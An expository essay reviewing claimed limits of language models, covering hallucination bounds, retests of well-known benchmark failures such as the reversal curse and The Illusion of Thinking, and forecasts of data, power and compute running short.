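Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared producing true statements with the apparently easier job of telling true statements from false ones. Without prompts, the argument goes as follows:

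1. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. Use the model as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*.
2. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/*E*, so together the model produces them at least a share *a* of the time.
3. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the training text. A well-calibrated model also puts about *b* of its own probability on rejected statements. Valid ones can account for at most *V*/*E* of this, so the rest falls on false ones.
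4. Test the judge on an even mixture of true and false statements. Its error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, so

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that threshold.

In the birthday example, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate must be at least 19.5% minus *δ*.

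The bound allows a model to never hallucinate if the last term, *δ*, is large. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which developers have trained to imitate text but not yet to be useful assistants. Their counterexample is a program that answers some questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates its training text very badly, so *δ* is large. Further training moves real models in the same direction, at least in calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that training and less so after it.

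Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still hallucinate because the tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% confident in its answer scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know". The researchers propose telling models to answer only above a stated confidence *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average.

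Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and it suits the company to put much of the blame on the field's tests, even though companies choose what to reward in training. Still, better scoring could reduce the problem, so it is not a permanent limit.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that hallucination is an intrinsic property of language models and not "a transient engineering problem". It lists four causes: theorems like the one by Xu and colleagues, faulty or missing training data, tests that reward confidently made-up answers, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Poor data and badly designed tests are engineering problems. The theorems do show that a system that must answer everything will make some errors, but they give no useful figure for the minimum error rate of a system that may decline to answer.

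A model that never guesses about birthdays must decline to answer many questions about them unless it can look up the dates. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs of a wider trade-off, in which models that go beyond their training data either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. A user can therefore reasonably ask how many errors a model makes at a given rate of refusal. Marcus's prediction that 2024 would bring no robust solution to hallucinations came true, but these proofs don't explain why, because they don't rule out a system that makes few errors and refuses only occasionally.

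### Limits on every machine

A few limits have no engineering workaround. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. No system can reliably state an arbitrary fact that appears in no record it can access. Kalai and colleagues add that even a superhuman AI can't violate the laws of computational complexity, and give decryption as an example. If a cipher is as hard to break as its designers believe, a system that runs on ordinary computers and lacks the key can only decline to answer or guess.

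These limits apply to anything that computes, so applying them to AI requires almost no assumptions about how the AI is designed. They matter to people who design ciphers or write software that checks other software. But they give little support to the forecast that AI will remain worse than people at some job, because people face the same limits. For example, people can't read a well-encrypted message without the key either.

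## Laboratory tests that found a failure, and later retests

Most claims about what AI can't do rest on a failed test rather than a proof. Researchers give a model a task that people find easy, the model gets it wrong, and they publish a paper concluding that systems of this kind lack some ability. Researchers have since repeated several of the best-known tests on newer models or under fairer conditions, so we can check how well those conclusions held up.

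### Why a failed test sets no ceiling

Solving a new problem shows that a model has the ability to do so, but failing may mean only that the model needed a better prompt, more time or a tool. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, concluded that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to check whether elicitation has brought out a model's full abilities.

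In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write data outside its allotted memory. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its commands. With this scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of the bugs at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

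Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test isn't strong evidence on its own. Its strength depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and a quick test would reveal the ability only 30% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has it is still 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If the testers work hard enough that the test would reveal it 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 5%. But testers have to guess how likely their test is to reveal an ability, and the people who measured 5% on the buffer overflows may well have thought their effort was adequate.

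Linguists make a related distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a language model can have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because of the test's other demands, such as answering in a strict format or writing out a thousand moves without a mistake.

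A model's defenders can easily abuse this distinction by dismissing any failure as a matter of performance. That explanation is useful only if it predicts that the failure will disappear when testers remove the extra demand. Several of the retests below check that prediction.

### Trophies, suitcases and the first digit of π

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs of sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test. They expected that word statistics alone wouldn't be enough for a program to do well, and that passing would take common-sense knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

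In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the questions right. By 2019, language models with some extra training on similar sentences scored about 90%. WinoGrande, a larger and harder collection, excluded questions that a program could answer from word associations. The best models of 2019 scored at most 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. Some of the models' success on the original questions had therefore come from clues the test's designers hadn't noticed. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande.

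Early systems fell short on the challenge, but larger models with more training closed most of the gap. The designers' assumption that a high score would show common sense held up less well than the test itself, since few researchers took the high scores as proof of it. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the designers, later co-wrote a history of the challenge titled "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge".

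The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven entries won prizes. One winning task was to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. If such failures grow with model size, building bigger models can't fix them.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon repeated the eleven tasks with models that had used about five times as much training compute. As model size increased, accuracy still fell on four tasks, followed a U-shaped curve on six, falling and then rising, and rose throughout on one. Showing the model one worked example, or having it write out its reasoning, improved results further. Their explanation was that each task contains an easier decoy task, such as recalling the usual value of π. Medium-sized models are capable enough to do the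 decoy task instead, and only the largest can also follow the actual instruction.

So increasing scale removed most of these failures, but four remained. The contest also gives a reason to be cautious about trend lines in general, because a trend that has reversed once can reverse again. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues reported a newer form of the effect, in which some reasoning models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, for instance when a simple counting question included irrelevant details.

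### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. For each condition, they invented 30 facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then trained GPT-3 further on these sentences and questioned it in both directions.

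Given a description, GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but almost never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data, paraphrases and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

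Berglund and colleagues concluded that language models trained in the usual way fail to make a basic logical deduction from their training documents. They added that the models can make the deduction when the sentence is in the prompt. The popular summary, that models can't get from "A is B" to "B is A", is imprecise. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, "a poodle is a dog" doesn't imply "a dog is a poodle".

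The cause seems to be the training objective. Next-token training on the Barrington sentence teaches the model to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one version of the task, GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80%, while Llama, a next-token model, scored 0%.

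*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even on the whole internet and may appear in only one order. It proposes training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact. Models trained this way did much better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computing.

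*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), the most recent retest, compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide some words and train the model to recover them. The training data included many facts in both orders, to teach the models that the relations are reversible, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one order.

| Training method | Made-up symbols | Nonsense words | Fictitious celebrities |
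|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Predict the next token after reading a copy with words hidden | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Fill in hidden words from both sides | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Either hidden-word method, never hiding the first name | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that a model learns the reverse direction only if training makes it predict the name. Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the internal representations of the models that succeeded, and found that the forward and reverse versions of a fact were about as far apart as unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored each fact as two separate entries rather than one they can use in either direction. The check could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link may exist.

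Of the older failures, this one comes closest to a durable bottleneck. Changing the wording, the data or the model's size did not remove it, but a new training method did. However, Coda-Forno and colleagues used small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and the limit applies only to recalling a fact from training. A chatbot that can look up Mary Lee Pfeiffer on the web can answer easily because the search puts the relevant sentence in its prompt. Asking a new model about her without a search tool is no longer a good test, since many articles about the reversal curse now mention her son.

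### "Still can't plan"

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, which later became PlanBench. In a planning problem, the model gets a starting position, a goal and a list of allowed actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program checks every step of the plan.

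GPT-4 later solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. When the researchers disguised the problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, without changing the logic, GPT-4 solved hardly any. They inferred that the models were matching familiar text rather than planning. In 2024 the same group tested the reasoning model o1-preview, which solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones.

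Models now get close to perfect scores on these tests. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own. But it scored 100% on three sets and over 90% on the fourth when used in a pipeline that translates each problem into a formal language and passes it to a planning program. Someone who tested only GPT-5.4 on its own could have concluded that the latest models still can't plan.

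PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, so a high score might not mean much. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave the language models no tools and compared them with specialised planning programs, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. In the disguised version, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planning program.

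| System | Problems solved out of 360 | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the competition winner on the ordinary problems and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. It was much weaker in some domains, solving only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The language models also needed banks of specialised chips, while the planning programs ran on one processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, which is easier to find than the shortest one.

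The claim that language models can't plan has failed, because newer models can. But the critics were partly right about the models they tested. GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised problems, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement mainly to its training in reasoning. Someone who had predicted in 2022 that models would learn to plan only after a change in training could reasonably claim to have been right.

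### Did the models train on the test?

The usual objection to results like these is that developers train their models on the published test or close copies of it. This is called contamination, and it happens even by accident, because both the tests and the training text come from the web. A contaminated score can reflect memorized answers rather than skill.

Mathematics contests can help check whether models have already seen the test questions, because a new contest takes place every year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, although people did better on it. The 2025 exam therefore doesn't seem to have been harder, and the most likely explanation is that the models had seen some of the 2024 questions.

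Testers can also alter old questions. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh, who also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*, and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 primary-school word problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the new versions. Most models did, though the strongest lost only a few percentage points or nothing.

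A second version added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Scores fell by as much as 65%, and o1-preview's fell from well over 90% on the ordinary problems to about 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models copy steps they have seen in training instead of reasoning logically.

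That conclusion was too strong for the evidence. Adding an irrelevant remark creates a different kind of problem as well as a new one, since nearly every number in a school problem matters, and a pupil might also wonder why the teacher mentioned the small kiwis. Changing only the names and numbers is a better test of memorisation, and the strongest models of 2024 had hardly any weakness left there, so that part was a shortfall. Irrelevant remarks have continued to distract models for longer, as the 2025 results on overlong reasoning show, but the drop in scores varies so much between models that it doesn't look like a fixed limit.

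Corrêa and colleagues used both kinds of check, with new problems and disguised versions of them. They also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it often identified the original domain despite the disguise. It did this for four of the eight domains, for instance identifying a puzzle about pushing things round a grid as Sokoban, a well-known video game, but never for the other four.

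If familiarity explained its success, the disguise should have hurt it more in the domains it couldn't recognise. Adding up the scores gives:

| Domains | Ordinary problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The four it recognised | 104 | 97 |
| The four it never recognised | 141 | 134 |

The loss was seven problems in each group, so recognising the domain made little or no difference. This is good evidence against simple recall, though it covers only eight domains.

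None of these checks can rule out that a developer trained a model on thousands of similar planning problems. Even so, a model that has practised on Blocksworld and can then solve new problems with hundreds of blocks has learned to solve Blocksworld problems, and the prediction that it couldn't has failed. The skill may not extend to other kinds of planning, such as planning a kitchen renovation. Testing that requires a kind of problem the developers are unlikely to have trained on, which gets harder to find as training data grows.

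### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues wanted a test that they could make gradually harder and that models wouldn't have memorised. They chose four puzzles and increased the number of pieces, running each size 25 times. An attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could not use tools.

| Puzzle | Task | Roughly where accuracy collapsed |
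|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks between three pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping | 4 counters of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
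| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Up to 30 blocks, depending on the model |

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond these sizes. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The paper appeared in June 2025, and newspapers reported it widely.

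A reply came out within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely drafted, raised three main objections:

- A boat that holds three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules, so some of the River Crossing problems had no solution.
- The Tower of Hanoi answers were very long, and models sometimes said that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
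- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials for firm statistics.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases in a revised version. They replied that the models were already failing with three pairs, a solvable case. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, a puzzle that can be solved in far fewer ways. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

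The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move usually came early, around the hundredth of 1,023 moves with ten disks, which one wouldn't expect if length were the only problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still failed at around eight disks.

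The program is harder to judge. Lawsen took it as proof that the models understood the puzzle and failed only at writing out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues answered that textbook solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled a correct program from memory. They compared the argument for allowing tools to a student's complaint about having to do an integral by hand when software can do it. That is a fair reason to ban tools from a test of unaided reasoning, but the result then applies only to unaided reasoning, while most people who read about a "collapse" wanted to know what AI systems would be able to do.

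Their finding that supplying a solution method didn't help is also less surprising for Checker Jumping, one of the two puzzles they tried. The method was to try every possible move and back up after a dead end, which leaves the model with nearly all the work of finding the solution.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a proper strategy for the same puzzle and tested only whether they could carry it out, again without tools. One of their methods uses a separate call for each move and shows the model only the current position. Another adds voting, where the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had already used task splitting and voting to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves.

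Voting works only if the model is usually right on each step. If it errs 8% of the time on a step, a majority of three independent answers is wrong about 2% of the time, and more votes reduce this further. If it errs 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps were easy, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few, so voting usually chose the wrong answer on those steps.

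Pushkin and Abbé got past these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers differed, then combining predictions made from neighbouring positions. With 13 counters of each colour, o4-mini's success rate was 76% with this method, compared with 0% with voting. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 counters of each colour, which take 323 moves. The hard steps also differed between models, so the difficulty seems to come from the model and not from the puzzle.

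The collapse was real for a single model writing out its answer in one pass, except in the unsolvable River Crossing cases, where it was an artefact of the test. It didn't stop systems built around such models. Newer models also break down only on harder puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles and found sharp collapses in all of them, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro generally coped with more complexity than the others.

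The collapse points in that study need careful interpretation, because any formatting error in an answer counted as a failure. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, a level that Utsho and colleagues included partly to check that models could follow the format. Failure by most models at that level suggests a problem with the test itself.

### Where does the failure go?

These cases suggest an order in which to investigate a new failure. The changes run roughly from cheap to expensive:

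1. Change the format. Reword the question, check that it has a solution, and accept the answer in another form.
2. Add tools and computation. Let the model run code, look things up, reason for longer or try several times, and split long tasks into parts.
3. Try a newer generation of models, using fresh problems as well as the old ones.
4. Change the training method.

The tester records the first change that makes the failure disappear. If a new format is enough, the failure was an artefact. If the model needs tools, the limit applies only to models working without them. If only a new training method works, the failure is a durable bottleneck, at least for the old method. Testers should also try changes together, since neither separate tokens nor written reasoning helped much on its own with letter counting.

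*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports a failure for which the second step makes a very large difference. Each problem has a hidden rule made of many small terms. A term is true if three particular inputs out of twelve are all on, and a switch decides whether the term counts. The rule's output depends on whether the number of true terms that count is odd or even, which makes this a new version of the old parity problem.

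The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples, and has to find the next term. To do this, it must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that out, and find which three inputs explain the rest, from 220 possible answers. About half of the known terms contribute to any one example, so with 127 known terms the model has to make about 2,000 small checks.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
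|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six misses with code at 255 terms were server errors. Because the rules are random, the models can't have memorised a program for a particular rule, so these results are better evidence than Lawsen's that a model can work out a procedure it can't reliably carry out by itself. Koplow and colleagues also let two small Qwen models solve one step with code and then took the code tool away. Both models fell to roughly chance on the next step, even though the working program was still in their context.

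This failure was still standing in late 2026, in a version of the paper that cites OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. It concerns frontier models working without tools, and nobody has shown that it will survive the next generation of models or a change in training. The same sequence gives these results for the other tests:

| Failure | What removed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
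| River Crossing with six or more pairs | Using solvable problems | Artefact |
| Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping | Code, or splitting the task and combining several answers | Limit on a single unaided answer |
| Winograd schemas | Larger models and more training | Shortfall |
| Inverse scaling tasks | Larger models, on seven of eleven tasks | Mostly a shortfall |
| PlanBench, including disguised versions | Newer models with training in reasoning | Shortfall |
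| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | Newer models | Shortfall |
| GSM-Symbolic, irrelevant remarks | Newer models reduced it | Unsettled |
| Reversal curse | Having the fact in the prompt; otherwise, a new training method | Durable for recall under next-token training |

It is hardest to tell whether a verdict depends on newer models or on new training methods, because companies change the size, the data and the training all at once and publish little about any of them. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in too many ways for an outsider to tell which difference made it able to plan. To settle the question, researchers have to control the training themselves, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did, and so far they can afford to do that only with small models.

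## Projections of data, power and computing running short

Laboratory tests look for limits in finished models. Other limit forecasts concern what developers need to build them, such as text, electricity and chips. A forecaster usually takes four steps:

1. Estimate the stock *S*, the total amount of the input that developers could use.
2. Estimate current use, *U*.
3. Estimate *g*, the factor by which use grows each year.
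4. Find when use reaches the stock. Use after *t* years is *U* × *g*ᵗ, so

*t* = ln(*S*/*U*) / ln(*g*).

If the stock of an input is 20 times current use, and use grows 2.5-fold a year, the input lasts 3.3 years. A stock five times larger would last only 1.8 years longer.

| Stock compared with current use | Use grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 7.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
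| 100 times | 11.4 years | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |

The formula compares the stock with the amount used in one year or one training run. That suits text, which developers can use again next year, but it would overstate how long a fuel would last.

When use grows quickly, even a large error in the estimated stock barely changes the projected exhaustion date. An error in the growth rate matters more, but neither matters if developers stop needing the input. Anyone who treats an exhaustion date as a limit on AI relies on a bridging premise that the formula doesn't support, namely that developers won't find a substitute, such as another source of data or a training method that needs less data.

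### Running out of text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, applied this method to language models' training text. They expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, with a median date in 2024. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the projection left out new techniques, and they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

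In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the median to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Other researchers had meanwhile found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss. These findings raised the estimated stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. Under the formula, a stock 30 times larger lasts an extra 3.9 years at that rate, which is almost exactly the change in the forecast. Adding private messages and closed social media would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

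The 2022 forecast correctly predicted how much text developers would use but underestimated how much was available. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so training sets passed the estimated stock of 10 trillion on schedule, but developers still had plenty of usable text left. The unqualified prediction that high-quality text would run out before 2026 was therefore wrong. The 20% estimate runs to 2040, so it can't be graded yet.

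Nobody can grade the 2024 version yet, but training sets seem to be growing more slowly than it assumed. At 2.4-fold a year, they would have grown from 15 trillion tokens to about 86 trillion by 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of training and 3.55 trillion in a later one. DeepSeek trained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Growth from 15 trillion to about 33 trillion is roughly 1.5-fold a year, which would delay exhaustion until late 2031. These totals can include repeated text, so the amount of distinct text may be smaller. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their figures, and may use more.

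Slower growth in training data could mean that good text is already scarce, or that developers have found better uses for their computers. Microsoft AI's report has evidence for both. It says that once a model has trained on all the distinct content in its dataset, further tokens bring little benefit. In one experiment, the team trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science and mathematics and the other with extra code. The first was better at predicting unseen scientific text early on, but the second overtook it midway through training. The team suspects that the cause was two scientific sources full of near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the first mixture and 0.3% of the second. The experiment didn't isolate that cause, but it suggests that developers can run short of varied text long before they run short of text overall.

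The shortage also depends on the language. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Korean, which has far less good text than English. Its developers prepared 19.7 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens written by other language models. Synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the training data in later phases.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

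People have also predicted limits to training on synthetic data. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and the output became steadily more uniform and less realistic. Shumailov's team called this model collapse, and many commentators concluded that AI models would get worse as AI-written text filled the web.

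That conclusion assumes that synthetic data replaces real data. Suppose a simple model learns an average from 1,000 measurements. It then produces 1,000 artificial measurements scattered around its estimate, and the next model learns from those.

- If each new batch replaces the old ones, every generation adds a sampling error of the same size. Calling its variance *v*, the total after ten generations is 10*v*, and it keeps growing.
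- If each new batch joins the old ones, the batch for generation *n* is only 1/*n* of the data, so it adds *v*/*n*². The total is *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is 1.55*v* after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65*v*.

In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, a basic statistical method, and found the same contrast in small language models. Keeping the old data means training on a larger set each time, and it only prevents the decline, since a model that copies its own output learns nothing new about the world.

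To improve, a model needs an outside check on what it writes. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output, and were unsure how far this would extend to ordinary language. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example of training on synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that DeepMind used about 100 times more computing to simulate games than to train the network on them.

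The result about model collapse holds for a closed loop, in which models train on the output of earlier models, but developers don't train models that way. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in the main phase of training and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources, and DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated pages. Such filters miss some text, and filtering may get harder as models write more of the web. So far this has added work to data preparation but has not limited progress.

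### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest models at leading companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. The reports mainly concerned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Many readers took them to mean that AI progress as a whole had stalled.

The narrower claim had some merit. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. OpenAI had released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but it didn't build GPT-5 by simply making the model larger still. This shows that enlarging pretraining had become a less attractive investment, but it doesn't show that doing so no longer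 improved models.

Companies had already begun to train models to reason. The basic method is reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes out several attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs the code that the model wrote.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that successful lines of reasoning become more likely.
4. The process repeats with new problems.

Developers can train a model on problems with a reliable checker, without more human writing. A model trained this way can also use extra computation when it answers, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Soon after the reports that progress had reached a limit, OpenAI announced o3, which scored more than ten times the previous best on FrontierMath.

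Critics continued to announce the end of scaling. In April 2025, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (Marcus, 2025) quoted the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov on Meta's disappointing Llama 4. Burkov said that 30 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters hadn't made the model better than "smaller reasoning models", and concluded that scaling model and data size was over. Even if Burkov was right, his comparison shows that developers had found another way to improve models, so it is poor support for Marcus's larger conclusion that language models are "not the way". A *Harper's* article written in September 2025 still said that AI was hitting a wall, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. A year later, OpenAI published the computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof that its AI agents had found.

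Microsoft AI describes its gains from reasoning training as log-linear, meaning that each further step up in performance requires multiplying the training effort. If a tenfold increase brings ten points, the next ten points need another tenfold increase. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, and that reinforcement learning gained so much because it started from almost nothing. These are reasons to expect further gains to be harder to achieve, but the forecast that AI would stall when pretraining slowed has still failed.

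### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Standing in late 2026 |
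|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Tight |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Tight, though packaging grew faster than planned |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Scarce in places, not stopping progress |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Far off |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 chips drawing 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 training run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, simpler arithmetic by two and longer runs by three. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts, the output of around six large nuclear reactors.

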